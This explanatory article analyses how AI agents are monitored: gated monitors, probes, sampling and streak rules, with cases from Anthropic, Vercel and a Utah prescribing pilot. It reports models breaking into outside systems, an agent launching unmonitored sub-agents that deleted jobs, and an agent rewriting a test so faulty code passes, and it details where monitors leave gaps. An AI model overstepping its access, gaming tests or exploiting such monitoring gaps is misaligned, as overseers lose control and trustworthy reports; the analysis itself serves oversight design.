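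The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the summer's cyber incidents occurred in traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the April update, because the monitoring pipeline that sampled at that rate excluded most evaluations.

The first scan was also incomplete. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a research organisation that had agreed to investigate independently. It contained evidence, stored for about seven months, of a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January.

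Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning and from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

This targeted search did far better than a random sample of the same size would have. The four incidents involved seven runs, and 9.2 million transcripts chosen at random would have had only a 13% chance of including any of them. But the first stage could be this selective only because the investigators already knew what they were looking for. A search for web addresses would miss the rewritten test in the invoice task.

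Finding the four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. A search that catches 47% of incidents would find all four about one time in twenty, and the investigators knew about these four when they designed theirs.

The four incidents are also a small test of the "never or at least twice" argument. In three of them, the searches found a single run, and only Opus 4.7 repeated its attack in other runs. But each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a monitor that sampled individual actions could still have had many chances to catch it.

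Anthropic argues that risk is low partly because it would have noticed a badly misaligned model. Mowshowitz doubts this because the company overlooked real attacks until events at OpenAI prompted a review. His objection is strong for evaluations but weaker for the coding agents used by staff, which Anthropic monitored much more closely.

### What a log makes possible

The retrospective searches depended on stored transcripts. In April, Anthropic was logging all of its reinforcement learning and most of its evaluations, although the offline pipeline processed little of either. An operator with a full log can check actions that the monitor skipped once there is a reason to look. Random sampling then saves computation without losing the evidence, but any harm may be months old by the time someone finds it.

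*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another incident, in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and these were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and staff learned about the agents from the damage.

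Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record of the agent's reasoning. In the two earlier deletions by Mythos Preview, the monitor had at least flagged the exchanges, so investigators could examine them.

Waiting for damage is also a poor substitute for monitoring, because people notice only the misbehaviour that breaks something they are using. In the invoice task, somebody would soon notice the deleted branches. But the rewritten test would make the program seem to work better than it did, and the company might not find out until customers complained about duplicate invoices.

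### How Anthropic widened its coverage

In mid-August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). At the time, its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

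On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. It had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and had built a blocking classifier for it, similar to the one for evaluations. It was also developing controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which is roughly what had happened in the unlogged deletion. It asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run continuously and to end any run that exceeded its permitted scope.

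Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. The monitors found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own test environments to reach outside resources. They did find several configuration errors that models had used, none of which had compromised an outside system.

Anthropic ran the new monitors on the recorded transcripts of the original three incidents. The blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The new offline monitors caught two of the incidents but missed the one Anthropic considers the most concerning, which involved Mythos 5. They would have missed it even at a sampling rate of 100%.

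## Using a cheap first check to decide when to consult the monitor

Most actions are harmless, so a monitor that reviews a random sample mostly reviews harmless actions. An operator can choose more carefully by putting a gate, a first check that takes little compute, in front of the monitor. If the gate finds nothing risky, the action runs without review by the monitor. Otherwise, the monitor reviews it.

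Monitoring then catches a bad action only if the gate sends it to the monitor (probability g, the gate's recall) and the monitor flags it (probability r, the monitor's recall on the bad actions it receives). Total recall is therefore g × r.

Suppose the billing firm stops sending the monitor a random tenth of actions and instead uses a first check that sends it 90% of bad actions and 10% of acceptable ones. The monitor still has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%.

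| | Random tenth | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the monitor checks | 2,000 | 2,160 |
| Bad actions among them | 20 | 180 |
| Bad actions flagged, out of 200 | 16 | 144 |
| False alarms | 99 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are real | 14% | 59% |

For about the same number of checks, the firm catches nine times as many bad actions. In practice there would probably be more false alarms, because the acceptable actions that a gate sends to the monitor look risky, and the monitor is likely to misjudge more of them.

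### Why the monitor can't make up for the gate

Total recall can't exceed the gate's recall, g. A perfect monitor would catch 180 of the firm's 200 bad actions, and the other 20 would run unchecked. If the gate's recall were 40%, a perfect monitor would catch 80.

The loss also depends on whether the gate drops actions that the monitor would have missed anyway. For example, if the monitor alone has a recall of 80% and the gate has a recall of 90%, total recall is 72% when their errors are independent. It stays at 80% if the monitor would have missed all the misbehaviour the gate drops, and falls to 70% if the monitor would have caught all of it.

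A first check can do worse than random sampling when an agent misbehaves repeatedly. If a monitor with 90% recall reviews a random 5% of actions, it has about a 60% chance of catching an agent that takes 20 bad steps. If a first check doesn't recognise that kind of step, it sends none of the 20 to the monitor, and the chance is zero. An absence of flags, however long it lasts, is then no evidence about that kind of misbehaviour.

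A monitor that reads the agent's earlier steps may still see a dropped action when a later one triggers a check, but by then the dropped action has already run. The operator can't estimate g from the monitor's records, since they contain none of the dropped actions, and has to check some of those separately.

### Detection with and without a gate

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (October 2026), Zhang, Yang and Xu of Purdue University measured how much detection is lost by using a first check to decide when to consult the monitor. They replayed recordings of four models attempting tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of 356 simulated workplace tasks in which an agent may do harm through carelessness or because someone asks it to. Each recording had two labels, one from a program that inspected the final state of the system and one from a language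 model that read the recording. The researchers kept the 303 recordings that both labels marked as clearly safe or clearly unsafe, which are probably easier to judge than average.

They split the runs by task, so that no test task appeared in the development set. The development set had 154 runs and the test set had 149, with 81 unsafe runs in each.

The gate consists of rules that check for either a single action, such as a command that matches a text pattern, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, uses the task description and the agent's recent steps to classify each selected action as "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" before it runs. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

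The researchers started with one broad rule, which selected every action that changes something or sends information out, and with generic instructions for the monitor. A language model then revised both over five rounds, using 80 of the development runs. After each round, the researchers kept the revision only if it raised this score:

J = TPR − FPR − λ · C/C₀

TPR is the share of unsafe runs flagged, FPR is the share of safe runs flagged, C is the average number of tokens per run, and C₀ is the starting version's average. With λ set to 0.1, halving the tokens was worth as much as detecting another five percentage points of unsafe runs. The five rounds raised J from 0.325 to 0.829.

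The score weights detection and false alarms equally, which suits data in which about half the runs are unsafe. If only one run in a hundred were unsafe, raising both TPR and FPR by one percentage point would add 99 false alarms for every additional unsafe run caught. An operator would then need to penalise false alarms much more heavily.

On the test runs, the three versions performed as follows:

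| Version | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action checked | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Tuning changed the monitor's instructions as well as the gate, so the rise from 37.0% to 72.8% doesn't measure the gate's effect alone. The untuned gate still sent 6.64 actions per run to the monitor, and the monitor's generic instructions probably explain part of the poor result.

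The tuned gate used about 29% as many checks as full auditing. If each unsafe run contained only one action that the monitor could recognise, a random sample of that size would have detected about 23% of the unsafe runs.

It also flagged only 4 of the 68 safe runs, while full auditing flagged 8. A monitor can raise a false alarm only about an action it receives, and suspicious verdicts add up more slowly when it receives fewer actions. But with counts this small, the difference could be due to chance.

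Full auditing detected 66 unsafe runs and the tuned gate detected 59. Full auditing detected ten that the gate missed, and the gate detected three that full auditing missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time, so the evidence that the gate detects fewer unsafe runs is only suggestive.

In five of the ten extra misses, the gate dropped the action that had triggered detection. These actions were a software upgrade, a call through Python that the gate's keywords didn't cover, a final report and two browser clicks. The recordings identify a click only by the page element's number, so the gate had no information about what the agent clicked. In the other five, the monitor received the relevant actions but judged them too mildly to flag the run.

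Full auditing caught 66 runs. In 61 of them (92%), the gate passed the decisive action to the monitor, which flagged 56 of those 61 runs (also 92%). The gated setup therefore caught 85% of the runs that full auditing caught. The gate may also have contributed to some of the monitor's five misses, because a run with fewer checks has fewer chances to receive three suspicious verdicts.

The tuned version did worse on runs it hadn't been fitted to. Detection fell from 95.0% on the tuning runs to 78.0% on the 74 validation runs, even though 32 of the 51 validation tasks had also appeared in tuning with a different model as the agent. On the test tasks, which were all new, it was 72.8%. An operator who relied on the tuning figure would have expected to miss one unsafe run in 20, but the tuned version missed more than one in four in the test. The false positive rate also varied, from 7.5% in tuning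 to 24.2% in validation and 5.9% in the test.

Anthropic's safety filter sometimes refused to process a check because the recording contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. Fourteen of the tuned gate's 59 detections depend entirely on these refusals. If refusals were not counted, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6% for the tuned gate and 64.2% for full auditing.

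### Gates made of lists and boundaries

Claude Code's auto mode first checks each action against fixed lists, which let through read-only tools, edits inside the project folder and anything the user's own rules allow. All other actions go to the classifier, including external tool calls, requests to start other agents and file operations outside the project. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the classifier now also reviews messages to other agents.

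The user's rules can let many actions through this first check without the monitor reviewing them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands. Auto mode suspends only the broadest of these permissions.

The classifier itself has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer under instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured the error rates after each stage:

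| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. It also clears about 11% of the real overreach that the first stage caught, so total recall is 0.934 × 0.889, or 83%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A more accurate second stage could therefore recover some of the loss, but couldn't raise total recall above the first stage's 93.4%.

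These rates describe the classifier's two stages, with no separate figure for the harm that the lists let through. After the safety lab Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave it more information about the code repository. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but this improvement helps only with actions that reach the classifier. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, after tests in which auto mode blocked a far larger number of dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

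OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. The first check is whether the agent asks to go outside the sandbox, and a second model reviews an action only if it does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox without review. The second model received the other 720 and denied seven.

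The sampling rate is 7.2%, but the sandbox also limits the damage that unreviewed actions can do. On the invoice task, deleting branches from the shared server would require network access and so trigger a review, but the agent could rewrite the test without leaving the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewer never receives actions that stay inside the sandbox, and that covering them requires other kinds of monitoring.

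### What each stage costs

With a gate, the average cost per action is:

c₁ + s × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the gate, c₂ the cost of the monitor, and s the share of actions the gate sends on. The monitor's cost depends on how much it reads and writes, so a monitor that rereads the whole history at every action becomes expensive on long tasks. If the 200 actions of the invoice task were equally long, that monitor would process about 100 times as much text as one that received only the current action, unless it could reuse earlier computation.

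Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested what this extra spending buys. Their roughly 6,200 transcripts cover two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. In the other, a web page or email contains planted instructions that the agent follows. The researchers measured how many harmful runs a monitor flags when it may flag at most 10% of harmless ones. If the monitor served as a gate, this would be its recall g. For one family of models, reading the full history and judging the agent's current action, they found:

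| Model size (parameters) | Split-up requests | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 78% | 46% |
| 4 billion | 90% | 73% |
| 9 billion | 93% | 88% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 99.8% |

A small model would make a reasonable first check for split-up requests. For planted instructions, using the smallest model as the first check would limit the whole system's detection rate to 46%, however good the monitor is. One language model wrote all the agents' replies in these transcripts, so the exact figures may not carry over to real traffic.

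Asking the monitor to think step by step made it write 38 to 113 times as much text. This slightly improved its ability to separate harmful runs from harmless ones on one model and slightly reduced that ability on another. Anthropic's second stage sharply reduces false alarms, but it also drops the instruction to block when in doubt, so its results don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The question put to the monitor mattered more. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In tests with planted instructions, one monitor scored 0.52 when asked about the intent of the conversation and 0.985 when asked about the agent's action, although it had the same history to read both times.

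Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how the costs divide in practice. They check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared three designs:

| Design | Computation (previous system = 100) | Share of traffic reaching the larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier for everything | 150 | 100% |
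| Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | about 10% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% |

The second design costs 5.4 times less than the first. A newer, better optimised classifier accounts for a factor of 3, and the gate accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The small model checked every conversation, at about a third of the larger model's cost per check. The larger model checked only the tenth that the small model sent on, so the small model accounted for (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/10), or about 77%, of the total cost. Sending on fewer conversations could have saved at most the remaining 23%, so saving more than that required a cheaper first stage.

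That first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes internally while it writes. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent on about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges, and the whole system flagged five. The probe can send on this many because a false alarm leads to one more check, not a refused answer.

Detection doesn't appear to have worsened. Hired testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier, five in 569,000 against the second design and one in 198,000 against the third. Those counts are too low to rank the designs. When the probe sends an exchange to the classifier, the final score combines both of their scores, which helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

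### Checks cheap enough for every action

A probe can also settle some cases by itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds, where a language model judges only the cases that score between them. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model, which costs more.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested a similar readout on agents. It uses the agent's internal state after the agent has reasoned about an action but before it writes the command. The researchers trained it on pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, which determined whether the action was allowed, so the readout couldn't succeed just by recognising dangerous commands.

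Each readout took under 20 microseconds and about a hundred-millionth of the computation the agent used for its turn. It had an AUROC of 0.94 and, depending on the model, flagged 84% to 98% of unauthorised actions and 7% to 14% of the same kinds of action when they were authorised. A language model that read the agent's reasoning was about as accurate, so the readout's advantage is that it needs less computation. The researchers recommend running the readout on every action and sending the flagged ones to a slower monitor or a person.

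They also found a reason to keep checking after the first intervention. When the readout flagged an action, they adjusted the model's internal state and had it redo the step. On one model, a single intervention prevented most violations at that step, but 70% of the prevented violations happened anyway within the next six steps. Applying the check to every action cut the share of episodes with a violation from 68% to 15%. On another model, the share fell only from 77% to 63%.

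However, the readout detects only the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised, so it gave no warning when planted instructions led agents to believe that the user had made the request. It would probably also miss the branch deletion in the invoice task if the agent thought that "old branches" included those on the shared server. Developers also need access to the model's internal state, which outside users of a commercial model normally don't have.

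### Vercel's 671 unreviewed code changes

Gates can also decide when to consult a person. The web hosting company Vercel used to require human approval for every change to its largest code base. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how a language model now labels each change as high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity count as high risk and need a human reviewer. Low-risk changes, such as those to styling, documentation and tests, can go ahead without one. Each assessment costs about five cents.

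During the trial, 671 low-risk changes skipped review, and engineers reverted none of them. Vercel put the upper limit on the revert rate at 0.6%, with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives a slightly lower limit, 0.45%, because it is one-sided.

This limit applies to changes like those 671, which the model labelled low risk and engineers didn't ask to have reviewed. Engineers chose to have 513 low-risk changes (43%) reviewed, and they may have picked the ones they were less sure about. They reverted two of the 513 and none of the 671. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time, so the comparison can't show whether review helps.

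The limit also counts only reverts, and a harmful change may never be reverted. To revert a change, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of fixing it in a later change. If engineers revert only one harmful change in five, the upper limit on harmful changes is about 2.8%, or 19 of the 671. Reviewers asked for corrections to 0.9% of low-risk changes, while engineers reverted 0.2%, so reverts probably miss much of what a reviewer would object to.

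The rewritten test in the invoice task shows how large the gap could be. Vercel's model would probably label the rewrite low risk because it changes only a test, and nobody would have an obvious reason to revert it because the program would seem to work.

Some dangerous changes may also get the wrong label. The model marks 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk. Vercel's two fixed rules catch some of the rest by sending very large changes and changes to protected files to a human reviewer. A change with a hidden security flaw that got past both the model and the rules would probably not be reverted quickly.

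The gate may have improved the human reviews that remain. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Even so, the one change that caused an incident and forced Vercel to withdraw a release had been labelled high risk by the model and approved by a human reviewer.

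## Skipping the monitor after a run of approvals

A gate selects which actions to check by what they look like, whereas a streak rule reduces checking after a run of approvals. Factory inspectors used streak rules long before anyone needed them for AI, and much of the mathematics also applies to monitoring AI agents.

### Dodge's plan for production lines

In 1943 Harold Dodge, a quality engineer at Bell Labs, published *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, meant for goods that come off a line one at a time. Its purpose, as Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, describes it, is to hold the share of defective units among accepted goods to a chosen low figure. A later Bell Labs paper, *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), gives the procedure:

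1. Inspect every item until i items in a row pass.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f₀ of the items.
3. On finding a defective item, return to step 1.

To see how much inspection this takes, let p be the share of defective items and q = 1 − p. From any starting point, the next i items are all good with probability q^i. Each failed attempt at a streak ends with one defect, and there are (1 − q^i)/q^i failed attempts on average. Since one item in every 1/p is defective, full inspection lasts for an average of

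u = (1 − q^i)/(pq^i)

items. During sampling, the inspector finds a defect with probability f₀p per item, so that phase lasts v = 1/(f₀p) items on average. The long-run share of items inspected is then:

F = (u + f₀v)/(u + v)

This simplifies to f₀/(f₀ + (1 − f₀)q^i). For an agent with i = 50, f₀ = 10% and a monitor that makes no mistakes, the plan works out as follows:

| Base rate (p) | Average length of full checking (u) | Average length of sampling (v) | Share of actions checked (F) |
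|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,930 actions | 100 actions | 96% |
| 1% | 65 actions | 1,000 actions | 16% |
| 0.1% | 51 actions | 10,000 actions | 10% |

An agent that misbehaves in 10% of its actions rarely gets 50 approvals in a row, so the monitor checks nearly everything it does. But the monitor checks an agent that misbehaves in 1% of its actions only slightly more often than one that misbehaves in 0.1%.

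The monitor checks half of the agent's actions when the base rate is about 2.2/i, where i is the number of approvals in a row required before the monitor starts skipping actions. For a streak of 50, that is a little over 4%. Transluce's figures for public coding sessions suggested a base rate of around one severe evasion in 3,100 actions. At that rate, the operator would have to require about 6,800 approvals in a row for half the actions to be checked.

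If a blocking monitor stops every bad action it receives, the bad actions that get through make up a fraction p(1 − F) of all actions. For this plan, that fraction peaks at about 2.2%, when the base rate is about 4.1%. At higher base rates, bad actions are frequent enough to keep the agent under full checking most of the time. Inspectors call this peak the average outgoing quality limit, and it is what Dodge wanted to guarantee. An offline monitor can't guarantee it, because the bad actions have already run by the time it checks them.

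### Skipping whole lots

Dodge extended the plan in 1955 to goods that arrive in lots, or batches. In skip-lot sampling, the inspector examines every lot until a set number in a row pass, then lets most through unexamined. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to read every trajectory at first and later only one in ten.

Many statisticians, including Dodge, later modified the original plan, which had "some undesirable features" according to a review by Hryniewicz. Some versions, such as Mikami's, have several levels of sampling.

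ISO 2859-1, the international standard for inspecting lots, has rules for switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection. The inspector starts with normal inspection, tightens it after rejecting two of five or fewer consecutive lots, and returns to normal after accepting five in a row. The inspector can move to reduced inspection only after a longer run of accepted lots, usually ten to fifteen, and only if production is steady and the responsible authority consents. Reduced inspection ends when the inspector rejects a single lot.

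Reduced inspection also ends if production becomes irregular, even if no lot has failed. An operator could copy this rule by returning an agent to full checking whenever its developer updates the model.

### When a streak rule beats a random sample

Suppose a company runs 100 equally busy agents. For ninety of them, 0.1% of actions are bad, and for the other ten, 10% are, but the company doesn't know which agents are which. It applies Dodge's plan to each agent separately, with a perfect monitor. In the long run, it checks about 19% of all actions and catches 89% of the bad ones. Checking a random sample of the same size would catch 19%.

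This is a strong argument for streak rules. The company doesn't need to know anything about its agents in advance, because the ten bad ones soon receive most of the checks. An agent that gets worse later also returns to full checking automatically at its first detected fault.

The gain comes entirely from differences between agents or changes over time. If all 100 agents had the same constant base rate, the plan would catch a share F of the bad actions, the same as a random sample of that size.

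On a single task, a streak rule can do worse than random sampling. In the invoice task, the bad actions are numbers 88 and 163 out of 200. Under Dodge's plan, a perfect monitor approves the first 50 actions and then checks a tenth of the rest, so it has a 19% chance of catching at least one bad action. The plan uses about 73 checks on average, including those made after it returns to full checking. Making the same number of checks at random would give about a 60% chance. The streak rule makes most of its checks at the start of the task, so it would have done better if the agent had misbehaved early.

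### How misses lengthen the streak

A real monitor sometimes approves a bad action, and the approval counts towards the streak. The chance that a checked action breaks the streak is therefore pr, the base rate times the recall, so 1 − pr replaces q in the formula for F. The table compares a perfect monitor with monitors that have a recall of 90% and 13.6%. The 13.6% figure comes from a test of human reviewers. The table leaves out false alarms.

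| Base rate | Share checked, perfect monitor | Share checked, 90% recall | Share checked, 13.6% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 93% | 18% |
| 1% | 16% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The weak monitor weakens the plan most in the first row, where the plan should work best. A perfect monitor would check an average of 1,930 actions from an agent with a base rate of 10% before checking was first relaxed. The weak monitor would check an average of 72. Overall, the weak monitor catches about 2.5% of this agent's bad actions under the streak rule, compared with 13.6% if it checked everything. Each miss lets a bad action through and also adds to the run of approvals that leads the operator to reduce checking.

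For the company with 100 agents, the weak monitor removes most of the plan's advantage. The company would catch about 2.4% of bad actions with the streak rule and 1.5% with a random sample of the same size.

False alarms have the opposite effect, because they end streaks that should have continued. With its 5% false positive rate, the billing firm would check about 68% of actions if every flag restarted the count, and most of the extra checks would be unrelated to the agent's behaviour. If a reviewer cleared the false alarms first, the share would fall to 14%, but the firm would then depend on that reviewer not to clear real misbehaviour.

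### What 50 approvals prove

After 50 approvals in a row, the exact form of the rule of three, (1 − pr)^50 = 0.05, puts the upper limit on pr, the base rate times the recall, at about 5.8%. The upper limit on the base rate is then about 6.5% if recall is 90%, but about 43% if recall is 13.6%. At the lower recall, the streak does not rule out, with 95% confidence, an agent that takes bad actions four times in ten.

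Ruling out lower base rates takes far longer streaks:

| Base rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Approvals needed, 90% recall | Approvals needed, 13.6% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 219 |
| 1% | about 330 | about 2,200 |
| 0.1% | about 3,300 | about 22,000 |

The 50 approvals also do little to distinguish a fairly good agent from a worse one. With a recall of 90%, an agent with a base rate of 0.1% gets 50 approvals in a row about 96% of the time, and an agent with a base rate of 1% does so about 64% of the time. The streak therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is the better one by only 1.5.

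These limits apply only to 50 actions that the operator chose in advance, such as the agent's first 50, and not to the 50 that finally complete a streak, because Dodge's plan gives the agent a new attempt after every fault. With a perfect monitor, an agent with a base rate of 10% is flagged an average of 193 times before it first gets 50 approvals in a row. Anyone who looked only at those 50 approvals would put the base rate below 5.8%, while the full record would show about 10%. The operator can restart the streak after a fault but should still count the earlier results when estimating the base rate.

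### When the past is a poor guide

Dodge calculated his limit for a process in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a process in which every item has the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but the limit is different.

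In the worst case, every item is good during full inspection and bad during sampling. With i = 50 and f₀ = 10%, each cycle has 50 good items followed by an average of ten bad ones, and the inspector catches only the last bad one. The other nine get through, so 15% of all items are undetected defects, compared with a limit of 2.2% for a stable process.

A model update can have a milder version of this effect, because the approvals that led to the lower sampling rate were for the old model's actions. Suppose 0.1% of an agent's actions have been bad for months, and an update raises that to 5%. With full checking and a recall of 90%, the monitor would first catch a bad action after about 22 actions, roughly one of them bad. At a sampling rate of 10%, it would take about 222 actions, 11 of them bad.

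Restarting the count at each update solves this problem but reduces the savings. If an agent takes 100 actions between updates and the operator requires 50 approvals each time, the monitor has to check at least half of the actions before sampling can begin. New tools and instructions can also change an agent's behaviour, so the operator has to decide which changes are big enough to restart the count.

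The actions in a streak also need to resemble the actions that the operator stops checking. In the invoice task, 90 of the 200 actions read or search files. An agent could collect 50 approvals for these alone, and the record would contain no evidence about how it deletes branches. The operator could keep a separate count for each kind of action, but the task has only 60 shell commands, web requests and uses of shared systems combined. Even if the operator counted those as one kind, the monitor could skip only ten of them after 50 approvals.

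Dodge's plan also treats every defect alike. An agent's mistakes range from a clumsy comment in the code to a deleted database, and a streak that is long enough for one may be far too short for the other. Suppose a check costs c and a bad action does harm worth H. A blocking check prevents prH of expected harm, so it is worth its cost as long as pr is above c/H. After n approvals, the rule of three puts the upper limit on pr at about 3/n. To be 95% confident that checking no longer pays, the operator therefore needs about

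n = 3H/c

approvals. At five cents a check, which is what Vercel paid for each risk assessment, a mistake that costs $5 to fix requires 300 approvals. A mistake that costs $10,000 requires 600,000. Few agents will ever take that many comparable actions between updates, so for severe harms the operator can't justify skipping checks by a streak alone.

The cloud company AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* similarly advises that riskier operations be ineligible for standing permissions or need fresh confirmation at regular intervals.

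### Promotion rules for agents

*Cadence*, the supervision system in which the gap between checks grows after each mild verdict, works much like Dodge's plan. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) has a more elaborate rule, in a framework for giving an agent more freedom as it proves itself. The agent moves up through the levels separately for each skill. It starts by observing, then produces drafts that a human reviews in full. At the next level, a human approves each output before it has any outside effect. At the highest level, the agent works alone under continuous monitoring, and the human steps in only for exceptions.

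After the observation stage, promotion depends on the correction rate, the share of consecutive outputs in a fixed-size window that needed human correction. The rate must be below a threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the operator has a reliable automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass it. A human must then authorise the promotion. Demotion happens automatically when the correction rate gets too high or the inputs look too unfamiliar.

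The human authorisation matters because an agent can pass the numerical tests by luck. Suppose each window has 50 outputs, the threshold is 5%, and the agent makes mistakes in a steady 10% of its outputs. The agent meets both correction-rate conditions in about one window in ten if the reviewer finds every mistake, and in about three in ten if the reviewer finds 13.6% of them. A human who authorises promotions should therefore look at the whole record, including the windows the agent failed.

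Taken literally, the improvement condition also excludes an agent that never needs correcting, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An operator would have to make an exception for an agent whose correction rate has long been near zero.

The demotion formula has a more serious weakness at the highest level, where a human reads only some of the outputs but the formula still divides corrections by all of them. If the agent gets half its outputs wrong, and a human reads one in ten and corrects every mistake found, the measured correction rate is only 5%. That would not trigger demotion at a threshold of 10%. Dividing by the number of outputs the human read would give the right figure. The framework's other checks for declining quality might still catch the problem.

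Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend monitoring the reviewer's engagement and periodically planting known mistakes (seeded checks) to see whether the reviewer finds them.

Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and had a language model score the quality of the answers, but it didn't test the promotion rule. Neither the pilot nor the *Cadence* experiments measured how much misbehaviour goes undetected when an operator checks less after a run of approvals, so the estimates here are based on the arithmetic.

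### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI in medicine under agreements that suspend certain state rules. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne, with what Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes as three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of them:

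| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs on some details, reporting one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. In both accounts, monitoring changes from blocking to offline before the sampling rate is reduced. Physicians therefore still review every case in the second stage, but a patient may have used a wrongly prescribed cream before a physician reads the case.

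To move to the next stage, the AI needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. An AI could meet the first two conditions and still be less reliable than they suggest. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of treating 100 patients without a serious adverse event, and a 61% chance of treating 500 without one.

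The pilot suits a streak rule better than most work by coding agents does. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, it covers only topical treatments, excludes severe acne and restricts the AI to preapproved treatment options. The cases are therefore fairly similar, and the worst likely mistake is much less serious than it would be with stronger drugs.

A 10% sample may still be slow to reveal a change. If the AI wrote 200 prescriptions a month in the third stage, a physician would read 20 of them at random. If an update raised the share of bad prescriptions to 5%, a month's sample would have a 36% chance of containing none. Reviewing every side effect helps with mistakes that patients notice, but patients might not report an ineffective cream.

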